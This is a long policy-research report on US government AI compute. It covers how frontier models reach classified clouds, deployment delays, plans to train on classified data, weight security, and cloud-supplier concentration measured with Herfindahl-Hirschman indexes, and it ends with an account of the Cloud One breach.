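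Later ownership figures suggest that companies have kept their lead. Five hyperscalers, including Meta, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Governments, universities and all other companies together owned at most 29%.

The gap between the largest government and company machines has also widened. In March 2025, El Capitan, the nuclear weapons supercomputer in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest company system. Its capacity of 44,000 H100e is now about 3% of Colossus 2's. Solstice, the machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, would have about 17% of Colossus 2's capacity if it were complete today.

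## Whether frontier models are trained inside classified facilities

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch inside a classified facility. Developers train their models in commercial data centres, and cloud companies copy the finished weights into classified regions for agencies to run.

### How a model gets into a classified region

GPT-4, the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet, took this route into Microsoft's Top Secret cloud:

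1. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 on Microsoft's commercial computers.
2. Microsoft spent 18 months building an isolated system for it, according to Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*. The service went live on 2 May 2024, and about 10,000 people could in theory have used it.
3. The intelligence agencies then had to test and accredit the service. They authorised it under ICD 503 in January 2025, and until then it was available only for testing.
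4. Agencies could then use it for real Top Secret work, subject to approval of their own systems.

Microsoft's preparations included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, the state where OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Even if this was the same machine, OpenAI had finished the training before Microsoft began isolating the system, so the overhaul is not evidence that GPT-4 was trained in a classified facility.

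A model developer doesn't need its own classified facility to deploy a model on classified networks. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Amazon supplied the cloud and Palantir the software platform.

### What goes in and what comes out

An installed model doesn't learn from the questions people ask it. Microsoft's GPT-4 could read secret files, but reading them didn't change its weights. Document search and fine-tuning are the two main ways agencies can make a model more useful with their own information.

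Document search, also known as retrieval-augmented generation, stores classified information outside the model. When an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches a library of reports that she has permission to read. It passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. According to German, such systems are often set to delete the exchange when the session ends.

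Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Microsoft's William Chappell said government customers could fine-tune the Top Secret GPT-4. On the same day, he told Bloomberg that the model was static. The two statements are compatible, because a model can stay unchanged in daily use even if an agency can fine-tune a version of it.

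According to *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025), Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds also offer tools for training open models, whose weights anyone can download. Some training inside classified regions has therefore been possible since at least 2025. It is unknown whether agencies have done any, or on how many chips.

According to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), prompts, answers and training data stay inside the Top Secret cloud, and OpenAI can't see them or use them to train other models. This is Microsoft's own assurance, but it is more credible because the cloud is air-gapped.

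People can still carry some knowledge out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* provides for cleared OpenAI engineers to help the government with its classified deployment. These engineers could, for example, tell their colleagues that a feature often fails, as long as they don't reveal anything classified. A developer gets much more information from millions of ordinary users.

### How long agencies wait for new models

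A researcher can measure the delay from either a limited preview or the general release to installation, authorisation or the first real use. For GPT-4, the choice between installation and authorisation changes the result by more than eight months.

| Model | Where | Public release | Reached government customers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft, Top Secret | 14 March 2023 | 2 May 2024, for testing | 415 days |
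| GPT-4 | Microsoft, Top Secret | 14 March 2023 | 16 January 2025, service authorised | 674 days |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft, Top Secret | 13 May 2024 | 16 January 2025, service authorised | 248 days |
| GPT-5.2 | Microsoft, Secret and Top Secret | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Microsoft, unclassified government regions | 26 June 2026, limited preview | 9 September 2026 | 75 days |

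The GPT-5.2 dates come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026). Microsoft says it sped up the release because of demand from government customers.

The fall from 674 days to 35 is probably due largely to work that Microsoft and the government had to do only once. Microsoft had to build the isolated system for GPT-4, and the government had to authorise the whole Azure OpenAI service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Phillips dates the approvals to September 2024 for IL4 and IL5, early 2025 for Top Secret and February 2025 for IL6. The service already had all of these approvals when GPT-5.2 arrived.

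GPT-5.2's fast arrival in the classified regions doesn't show that they are always a month behind. GPT-5.6 took longer, 75 days, to reach even Microsoft's unclassified government regions, judging by OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). That figure somewhat overstates the delay because it counts from a limited preview rather than the general release. Microsoft's September announcement covered only the unclassified regions, so it gives no date for GPT-5.6 in the Secret or Top Secret clouds.

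Even approved projects can be delayed. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Amazon's GovCloud had Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-July 2026. AWS published setup instructions in its newsletter for the first half of that month but didn't say when the model arrived, so the newsletter can't be used to calculate a delay. The instructions show that this unclassified government region is still tied to the commercial cloud, because an administrator has to accept the model's licence in an ordinary commercial AWS account before anyone can switch it on in GovCloud. The model runs inside GovCloud, and Amazon says the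 data stays there too.

The release delay also differs from the age of the model in use. If a region gets a model 35 days after its release and then receives nothing new for nine months, its users are left with a ten-month-old model. A researcher should record both the delay and the age.

Agencies may also get the model without the features that make it useful. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one US official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or build agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The Pentagon, however, says the platform's users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The official's account still shows that a release date alone can understate the gap.

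### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies are for future deployments on its classified networks, and do not show that eight new models are already running there. The War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6 and IL7. A model can be used only after a final contract, authorisation, installation and approval of the customer's own system.

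Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or how much it would pay. The article also reported that the companies' AI was "now approved" for IL6 and IL7, but the unfinished contracts fit better with DefenseScoop's doubts about whether all eight had authorisation.

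For some of the companies, the announcement covered existing arrangements. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced in early March, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Microsoft already had authorisation for OpenAI's models at IL6 and Top Secret, and had offered GPT-5.2 at both levels since January.

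In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic up to $200 million each for prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract records through a lawsuit.

Authorisation is also weak evidence of use. OpenAI's models had IL6 approval from February 2025, but DefenseScoop reports that when GenAI.mil began in December 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the Pentagon's four original AI partners whose models were used in the department's classified work.

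By September 2026 there was better evidence of classified use for two of the eight companies, OpenAI and xAI. (xAI is now part of SpaceX, which is why SpaceX is on the May list.) Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models. He said that users of Maven, Palantir's military software, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. His comments suggest that OpenAI's and xAI's models were in use on classified systems. The amount of classified use is unknown for the other companies.

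### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The plan would start with a finished commercial model, so it wouldn't mean training a frontier model from scratch. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, it would work like this:

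1. The Pentagon first tests how well models perform after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.
2. It places a copy of a company's model in a data centre accredited for classified projects.
3. The company trains the copy on classified data, which the Pentagon continues to own.
4. In rare cases, company staff with suitable security clearances may see the data.

The evidence comes from one unnamed defence official and, for the arrangements in the data centre, two people familiar with such work. The Pentagon didn't comment, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

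Models could already learn from classified data, because Microsoft had offered fine-tuning in its Top Secret cloud since 2024. The Decoder therefore overstates the change when it says that models could previously only read such data. The difference was that the companies themselves would train on the data, which would bring their staff closer to it and could involve much larger training runs than an agency would attempt alone.

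The official expected training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks. Document search can give a model a fact it lacks, but it is less effective for teaching it a skill, such as recognising a type of vehicle in a poor radar image. A model can learn that from thousands of labelled examples, many of which may be secret.

Training also mixes information from different compartments. An analyst who works on Iraq, for example, normally can't read reports from agents in China. If an agency trained one model on both sets of reports and gave it to everyone, the Iraq analyst might get an agent's name out of it by asking the right question. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for secure AI search, told German.

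Training the model to refuse such questions would help, but users often find wordings that get past refusals. It is safer to train a separate copy for each compartment, but an agency with ten compartments then needs ten copies, none of which can connect information from two compartments. Covering every combination of compartments that an analyst might have access to would take up to 1,023 copies. Document search avoids the problem by checking each user's permissions when it looks for files, although it will still reveal a secret that someone has filed in the wrong place.

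An agency can reduce the risk by having the model search for facts and training it only in skills that don't depend on names or sources. The Pentagon's plan to begin with satellite images fits this approach. Some risk remains because a model can memorise unintended details from its training examples.

### What "military-tuned" means

Models described as "military-tuned" appeared about six months after the training plan was reported, but they probably did not result from that plan. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported their arrival on GenAI.mil on 31 August. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls them ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government.

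A model trained on Secret data could reveal it, so the Pentagon would have to treat the model's weights as Secret and keep them off GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. So it is very unlikely that either model was trained on classified data, unless someone made a serious mistake.

The tuning method is unknown. It could be further training on unclassified military documents, different rules about which requests the model refuses, or little more than standing instructions to use military terms. Of these, only further training would certainly change the model's weights.

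*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document with a clause asking OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the clause comes from a draft and isn't in the final contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but not that OpenAI supplied it. No public evidence connects the clause to ChatGPT Mil.

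It is also unknown whether any company has begun training on classified data. The Pentagon could keep such a project secret, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Should frontier models be trained in classified facilities?

The best reason to train a frontier model from scratch in a classified facility is to protect its weights. A foreign intelligence service that copied them would get the model without paying for the training. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research institute RAND described five security levels for AI developers, based on the attackers they can probably stop:

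| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND's recommendations for SL5 include completely isolated networks for training and research. Classified regions already have isolated networks, guarded buildings and cleared staff, so they seem well suited to training frontier models.

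But the protection lasts only while every copy of the weights stays in such a facility. To sell a model, a developer has to run it in ordinary data centres around the world, and a thief can attack whichever copy is least protected. Training in a classified facility would protect a commercial model until its release but do little afterwards. It would be more useful for a model that the developer keeps for its own research or builds only for the government. Even then, clearances don't stop every insider. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he copied Top Secret files from the National Security Agency.

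The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, with new technical standards and protection against the most capable state attackers. It focuses on facilities where agencies run models on sensitive data. Although the plan is sometimes cited in this debate, it doesn't propose moving the training of commercial frontier models into classified facilities.

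Scale is a serious obstacle to training frontier models inside classified facilities, since even after Amazon's planned expansion, one region could perhaps support only a single large training run.

The shortage of eligible staff may be harder to fix than the shortage of chips. The IL6 rule that operating staff must be cleared US citizens would exclude the many foreign researchers at leading AI companies. A company could let uncleared researchers write code outside and have cleared colleagues run it inside, but training a frontier model involves constant small corrections. If each one had to wait for someone to carry it across the air gap, a problem that normally takes an hour to fix could take days.

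Slow accreditation would also waste computing power. If new chips kept improving at the rate estimated earlier, chips left idle for the typical 12 to 18 months would provide 25% to 35% less computing power per gigawatt than new ones when training began. The operator could avoid most of this loss by installing the chips last, but would still have to transfer every later software update across the air gap.

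A classified cluster is also expensive because it can serve only cleared users. When a commercial developer finishes a training run, it can use the same chips to serve paying customers the next day. The government would have to find enough work for a classified cluster or pay for idle chips.

These costs seem too high for the limited protection if developers intend to sell the model. The case for training inside a classified facility is stronger for a secret government model, especially if the government starts with commercial weights and only has to pay for further training.

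### A secure commercial site is not a classified one

Developers can adopt many of the same protections without classified status. A company could build a training site with an isolated network, armed guards and strict limits on how much data can leave, and still employ vetted foreign researchers. It could install new chips without waiting for SCIF accreditation and sell the finished model to anyone. The site might protect its model weights better than some classified regions do, but it would not be allowed to hold secret government data.

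RAND's SL5 and the Defense Department's IL5 have similar names but measure different things. SL5 describes the attackers that a developer can stop from stealing its model weights, while IL5 describes the sensitivity of the government data that a cloud service may hold. A site could therefore reach SL5 without government approval, and an IL5 authorisation doesn't show that a site could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights.

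Whether chips count as government capacity depends on who has reserved them and what data they may hold. Suppose a developer builds a highly secure 500-megawatt site to train commercial models. At 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt, the site has about 450,000 H100e, none of which counts as government or classified capacity. If the government later reserves a 50-megawatt hall there and accredits it for Secret work, about 45,000 H100e become classified capacity and the other 405,000 remain commercial.

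## Measuring how few companies supply them

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all hold the Pentagon's main cloud contract, but Amazon and Microsoft have received 83% of the money so far. A count of suppliers doesn't reflect that imbalance. The Pentagon's cloud programmes appear about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal suppliers, according to an index that accounts for each supplier's size.

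### How contracts decided who could build

Amazon's lead goes back to 2013, when the CIA hired it to build a cloud for all the US intelligence agencies. The contract, called C2S (Commercial Cloud Services), allowed only one winner, which would install and run a copy of its public cloud on government premises. Bidders had to have a large public cloud already, so a company couldn't start out as a specialist in secret work.

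Five companies bid for a CIA cloud contract, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts. The CIA calculated Amazon's price at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million, but chose Amazon because it rated Amazon's technical approach higher and its risk lower.

IBM protested, and GAO partly agreed. It found that the CIA hadn't compared the two companies' prices on a common basis and had relaxed a software security rule for Amazon alone. Amazon then sued to stop the CIA from reopening the competition. Judge Wheeler let Amazon keep the contract, ruling in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013) that IBM had never had a chance of winning it.

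The $600 million often given as the value of C2S was the maximum for its first four years of orders. The contract could run for about ten years, and Amazon's guaranteed minimum was $25 million.

The contract also positioned Amazon to sell to other agencies. Amazon built its first Top Secret and Secret regions under C2S and opened the Secret one to customers outside the intelligence agencies, according to Rama's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks*.

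In November 2020 the CIA chose five companies for the follow-on contract, C2E (Commercial Cloud Enterprise): Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. They compete for individual orders over 15 years. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reports that procurement documents put the value at "tens of billions" of dollars, but that the CIA never disclosed a ceiling. Amazon was still the only cloud infrastructure company with all the security approvals the work needed, so the other four couldn't yet fulfil some of the orders they could compete for. How the CIA has since divided the orders is unknown.

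The Pentagon also first planned to use one supplier. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Copp and O'Brien (2022) describe a long legal battle and accusations that politics had influenced the award.

JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), has four suppliers. The Pentagon at first considered only Amazon and Microsoft capable of the work, according to Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract*, but later invited Google and Oracle to bid. All four won contracts in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

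JWCC's successor is running late. MeriTalk reports that DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency, planned to launch it in early 2026 as "JWCC Next", but then made it the top tier of a larger three-tier scheme. The top tier is now called JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core. DISA asked for bids in September 2026, with a deadline of 6 October and a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. There was no public sign of an award by early December.

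The Core contract is open only to US-based hyperscalers and covers every level from unclassified to Top Secret (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). Smaller cloud companies will have to wait for a second contract, Premier. DISA expects to request final bids for it in early 2027 and choose winners in the third quarter (Washington Technology, 2026, *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract*).

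### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, the highest possible score. A market with four suppliers holding 25% each scores 4 × 625, or 2,500.

Squaring market shares gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index converts it into an equivalent number of equal suppliers, which is easier to picture. For example, a market with an index of 5,000 is as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers, even if it has more than two companies.

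The US government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Four equal suppliers would already exceed that.

### Cloud One, a worked example

Cloud One is an Air Force programme that gives military software teams ready access to commercial clouds. In early 2026 the Air Force made a separate award to each of the four hyperscalers, and the maximum values are public:

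- Amazon's award is worth up to $581.3 million, according to the Pentagon notice in EnvZone's *Amazon Web Services Secures $581.3M Air Force Cloud One Program Contract* (2026).
- Microsoft's is worth up to $170.4 million, according to the notice in Defense Daily's *Contract Award*.
- Oracle's is worth up to $88.1 million, a figure that Washington Technology's *Oracle books $88M Air Force Cloud One contract* (2026) rounds to $88 million.
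- Google's is worth up to $7.6 million, according to the contract database HigherGov (2026).

| Supplier | Maximum value (disclosed) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $581.3 million | 68.6% | 4,706 |
| Microsoft | $170.4 million | 20.1% | 404 |
| Oracle | $88.1 million | 10.4% | 108 |
| Google | $7.6 million | 0.9% | 1 |
| Total | $847.4 million | 100% | 5,219 |

Cloud One's index is about 5,220, more than twice the figure for four equal suppliers. Although Cloud One has four suppliers, it is as concentrated as a market with 1.9 equal ones. Amazon's share accounts for nine-tenths of the index, and removing Google would barely change it.

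The awards began within a few weeks of each other and can all run until 7 December 2028, so their values can be compared without adjusting for length. The records for Microsoft and Google show a first term ending on 7 December 2026, so the Air Force has to extend both orders before it can spend the full amounts.

The database entry for Microsoft's order, also on HigherGov (2026), lists a maximum of $128.0 million instead of $170.4 million. The reason for the difference is unknown. Using the lower figure raises Amazon's share to 72% and the index to about 5,590.

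A researcher could also include the wrong companies. The Air Force awarded Leidos, a defence contractor, $455 million for Cloud One's system design and shared services. Adding Leidos as a fifth supplier would cut the index to about 3,430, but the programme would still have only four clouds to choose from.

### Why contract ceilings are a poor measure

A ceiling is the most an agency may spend, and it can spend far less. When the Air Force made the Cloud One awards, it committed less than 1% of the $847 million. AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract* reproduces the notice for Google's place on JWCC, which had a $9 billion ceiling and no money committed. The Pentagon commits money only when it places an order.

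Orders placed are therefore a better basis for an index. By September 2026 the Pentagon had committed about $1 billion through JWCC, roughly a ninth of the ceiling, after almost four years. Amazon had 55%, Microsoft 28%, and Google and Oracle 17% between them. The exact split between Google and Oracle isn't public, but the index can still be calculated within a narrow range:

1. Amazon and Microsoft contribute 3,025 and 784, which makes 3,809.
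2. If Google and Oracle have equal shares, they add about 145, for a total of roughly 3,950.
3. If one of them has almost the whole 17%, it adds about 289, for a total of roughly 4,100.

JWCC is therefore as concentrated as a market with about 2.5 equal suppliers, which makes it less concentrated than Cloud One. The two programmes overlap because at least the Microsoft and Google awards for Cloud One are JWCC orders, so adding their totals would count that money twice.

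Even actual spending doesn't measure computing power, because agencies also pay for storage, databases, software and support. The sums are small by the standards of AI data centres. At the earlier estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the full $847 million for Cloud One would build only about 28 megawatts, or 2% of the 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon plans to add for US agencies. Amazon must expect most of its return from other contracts, some of them probably secret, or from future demand.

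Counting regions gives yet another result. Of the 19 named regions for American agencies, Microsoft has eight, Amazon six and Oracle five, which gives a concentration index of about 3,460.

| Measure | Largest supplier | Index (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal suppliers, for comparison | None | 2,500 |
| Named regions for American agencies | Microsoft, 42% | 3,460 |
| JWCC orders by September 2026 | Amazon, 55% | 3,950 to 4,100 |
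| Cloud One maximum values | Amazon, 69% | 5,220 |
| C2S, 2013 | Amazon, 100% | 10,000 |
| AI chips in classified regions | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row matters most for AI, but no supplier has published the figures needed to fill it. Amazon's share of the chips could be larger or smaller than its share of the spending.

Missing values can also distort an index badly. The Department of Homeland Security is buying department-wide cloud services through a programme called Cumulus. It awarded Amazon nearly $2.6 billion, according to FedScoop's *AWS secures $2.6B DHS-wide cloud project*, and Oracle up to $567.9 million, according to GovCon Wire's *Oracle Books Potential $568M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract*. Those two awards alone give an index of about 7,060. But the department also planned awards of unknown value to Microsoft and Google, so the correct entry for Cumulus is "unknown".

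### Does government demand add to concentration or reflect it?

AI computing was becoming more concentrated well before Amazon announced its government expansion. The combined share of five hyperscalers, including Meta, rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's figures.

The 71% is a combined share, so it can't be compared directly with the indexes above. If the five companies had equal shares of it, they would contribute about 1,010 to a worldwide index, and unequal shares would contribute more. The 71% also counts chips by owner, so it includes those that Meta uses for its own products and doesn't rent out.

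Government demand is too small to explain much of the rise. The Pentagon committed $1 billion through JWCC in almost four years, which is less than 0.5% of what Amazon alone expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. The intelligence agencies' spending is secret, but even if C2E reached $60 billion, that would average $4 billion a year, divided among five companies. Demand from AI developers and other businesses is a far more likely cause.

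Government decisions have mattered much more in the classified market. In 2013 the CIA chose Amazon as its only cloud supplier, which gave the company a head start of about seven years over Microsoft in Top Secret work and a longer one over Oracle and Google. For most of that period, the index for Top Secret commercial cloud was effectively 10,000.

The classified market has since become less concentrated, while ownership of the world's AI chips has become more concentrated. But the government still chooses from companies that grew large by serving commercial customers, because few others can provide services on the scale its contracts require.

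### Why few companies can enter

A company bears most of the costs of a classified cloud before it receives its first payment. A newcomer needs a government sponsor, a secure building and cleared staff, and must pay for the building and staff during an authorisation process that can last more than a year. Amazon and Microsoft can cover these costs from their commercial profits, but a smaller company may have to borrow the money without knowing whether any agency will place an order.

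The services are also expensive to duplicate. A database that works in the ordinary cloud needs a second version inside the air gap, with its own updates, tests and support staff, and perhaps a third at another classification level. Much of this costs the same however many customers use it. If these fixed costs were $100 million a year, a supplier with $500 million in classified revenue would spend a fifth of it on duplication, and a supplier with $50 million would lose money.

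Agencies then add their own size requirements. For Cumulus, the Department of Homeland Security required suppliers to run 100,000 virtual machines and provide hundreds of petabytes of storage. The department argued that this wasn't unduly restrictive because a department-wide service needs that capacity. That may be true, but the requirement was so large because the department was buying for all its agencies at once. A supplier too small for the whole department might have been able to serve one agency.

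Some agencies award contracts without open competition. Before making any Cumulus awards, the Department of Homeland Security (2026) announced that it expected to give non-competitive contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and to hold a separate competition for other companies. The Pentagon's notices list Amazon's and Microsoft's Cloud One awards as sole-source, and the database shows one bid each for Microsoft's and Google's orders.

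A single bid can have an ordinary explanation. When the Air Force wants Google's cloud for teams that already use it, for example, only Google can supply it directly. Competition should happen earlier, when a team picks a cloud, but a team with years of software built on Amazon's services has little reason to consider the alternatives.

Legal challenges may not help outsiders much either. DISA gave Amazon a $76 million order and Microsoft a $65 million order, both without competition, to move Navy systems to their clouds. G2 Ops protested both orders. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026) reports that GAO rejected the protests in February.

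### Credits and discounts

Amazon has offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits for moving more work to its cloud under their existing contract. According to Amazon, CIA director John Ratcliffe has confirmed that the CIA will take part.

Amazon says the credits offer agencies a way out of "rigid vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on the companies that supply their older systems. The credits probably will help, since the cost of moving is a large part of why agencies keep those systems. But an agency that uses the credits becomes dependent on Amazon instead.

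Suppose Amazon's credits cover the $10 million cost of moving an agency's system, and the agency then pays Amazon $8 million a year to run it. A rival later offers the same service for 10% less, which would save $800,000 a year. If a second move costs another $10 million, the agency would need more than 12 years to recover the money. The rival could offer its own credits, but a small company could afford far fewer than Amazon.

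Amazon has similar offers for other customers. Its agreement with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, gives federal agencies up to $1 billion in discounts through 2028, according to Jain's *Amazon Web Services To Provide US Government Agencies*. The agreement includes credits for training staff to use AWS, and those skills are less useful on a competitor's cloud. Defence contractors can get up to $20 million in credits over three years for Amazon's Secret cloud.

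The two $1 billion offers are separate deals, one tied to the intelligence agencies' contract and the other for federal agencies in general. Both figures are maximums.

The effect of these offers grows over time. CRN's *AWS Wins $581M Cloud Deal From U.S. Air Force's Cloud One Program* reports that defence cloud contracts usually last longer than commercial ones and are difficult to replace. DISA has tried to address this in the new Core contract by requiring suppliers to let customers move data and applications out in standard formats. This should make it easier to move files or a simple program, but it will help less with an application that depends on features only one cloud has, because developers would have to rewrite parts of it.

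### Signs of more competition

C2E and JWCC show that the government has moved away from relying on one supplier. Smith (2026), in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*, reports that in June 2026 the Navy gave each of the four JWCC suppliers a single order covering all the Navy's use of that supplier's cloud. The Navy wants competition on price, a wider choice of services and fewer single points of failure.

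The same arrangement could favour the largest supplier. The Navy expects to save money because cloud companies give steeper discounts on larger orders. If Amazon already has most of the Navy's work, it can offer the steepest discount on the next project, and winning that project would increase its share. Checking whether this is happening would require the value of each Navy order, because the existence of four orders doesn't show that the work is evenly divided.

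CoreWeave could become a new supplier of AI infrastructure for classified work. On 30 July 2026 it announced an arrangement with Leidos to put its AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for intelligence and defence agencies. According to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026), Leidos will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. CoreWeave already has plenty of experience with AI chips but lacks these other capabilities.

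This is a practical way round several of the barriers. CoreWeave doesn't have to learn the accreditation process from scratch, and it can specialise in AI instead of duplicating hundreds of ordinary cloud services. Government work would also reduce its dependence on a few very large customers.

For now the arrangement counts as "announced", and its chip count is unknown. If a newcomer took 10% of JWCC's spending, drawn proportionally from the four current suppliers, the index would fall from about 4,000 to 3,340, still well above 2,500. CoreWeave and, to varying degrees, the four hyperscalers rely on Nvidia's chips, and an index of cloud companies doesn't measure that shared dependence.

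### A choice of models is not a choice of infrastructure

An agency can have many AI models to choose from and still depend on one cloud company. Suppose it divides its work equally among models from four developers, all running in Amazon's classified regions. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is then 2,500 for models but 10,000 for infrastructure. If the agency instead runs one developer's model equally on four companies' clouds, the index is 10,000 for models and 2,500 for infrastructure.

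The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies show why infrastructure suppliers should be counted separately from suppliers of models and AI tools. Four of the eight were the hyperscalers that already supplied its cloud infrastructure. The agreements with the other four may widen the choice of models and AI tools, but the announcement didn't show that any of those companies would run its own classified data centre.

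Models are also easier to replace than clouds, as the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to other developers showed. A new model can often use the same documents and software, although users have to test it and adjust their instructions. An agency that changes clouds also has to move its documents and software and get new approval for each system. If it only replaces Claude with another model in the same Amazon region, it remains an Amazon customer.

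Sometimes choosing a model also means choosing a cloud. When GPT-4 became available in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud in 2024, an agency that wanted it for Top Secret work had to use Microsoft's cloud, even if its data was in Amazon's regions. Open models avoid this problem, because an agency can copy the weights to any authorised cloud that has suitable chips.

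## What can go wrong when governments depend on these suppliers

Four cases since 2025 show different ways that relying on outside companies for secure computing can fail. Hackers broke into a shared Air Force platform, and Microsoft turned out to be using engineers in China to help maintain its clouds for the Pentagon. Microsoft also cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, and the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic. That dispute was largely public, but journalists, rather than official overseers, revealed the other three problems.

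### Hackers in Cloud One

Hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force programme that combines the four hyperscalers' clouds, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026). In 2023 the programme's leaders had claimed a "100% success rate" against attackers. Workers discovered the intrusion during an upgrade in late October or November 2026. *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, dates the break-in to early 2026. If both accounts are right, the hackers went unnoticed for roughly seven to eleven months.

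One source told Reuters that the hackers exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, which administrators use to manage everything on the platform. From there, they could in theory have checked which military aircraft were ready to fly or where spare parts were going. Cloud One also runs a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations, and another that combines air defence radar data from across North America. It is unknown who the hackers were, which of these systems they looked at and whether they stole anything.

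The Impact Level of the exposed systems is also unknown. The Associated Press's one unnamed source said the breach didn't affect classified or mission-critical systems, which would put the exposed data at IL5 or below. The source also called the breach a "minor nuisance", which is harder to accept because even unclassified records of munitions and personnel would be useful to an enemy.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the cloud companies or the Air Force were at fault. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition* describes a service that the Air Force sets up and secures once, so that each team doesn't have to. If the flaw was in that shared setup, the Air Force and its main contractor were probably responsible. If it was in Amazon's or Microsoft's own software, that company was probably responsible, unless it had issued a fix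 that nobody installed.

It is unclear even which company was the contractor when the Cloud One break-in happened. Leidos told DefenseScoop that it took over from SAIC in May, after the reported break-in but before it was discovered (*Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Leidos took over in 2025, which would make it the contractor throughout.

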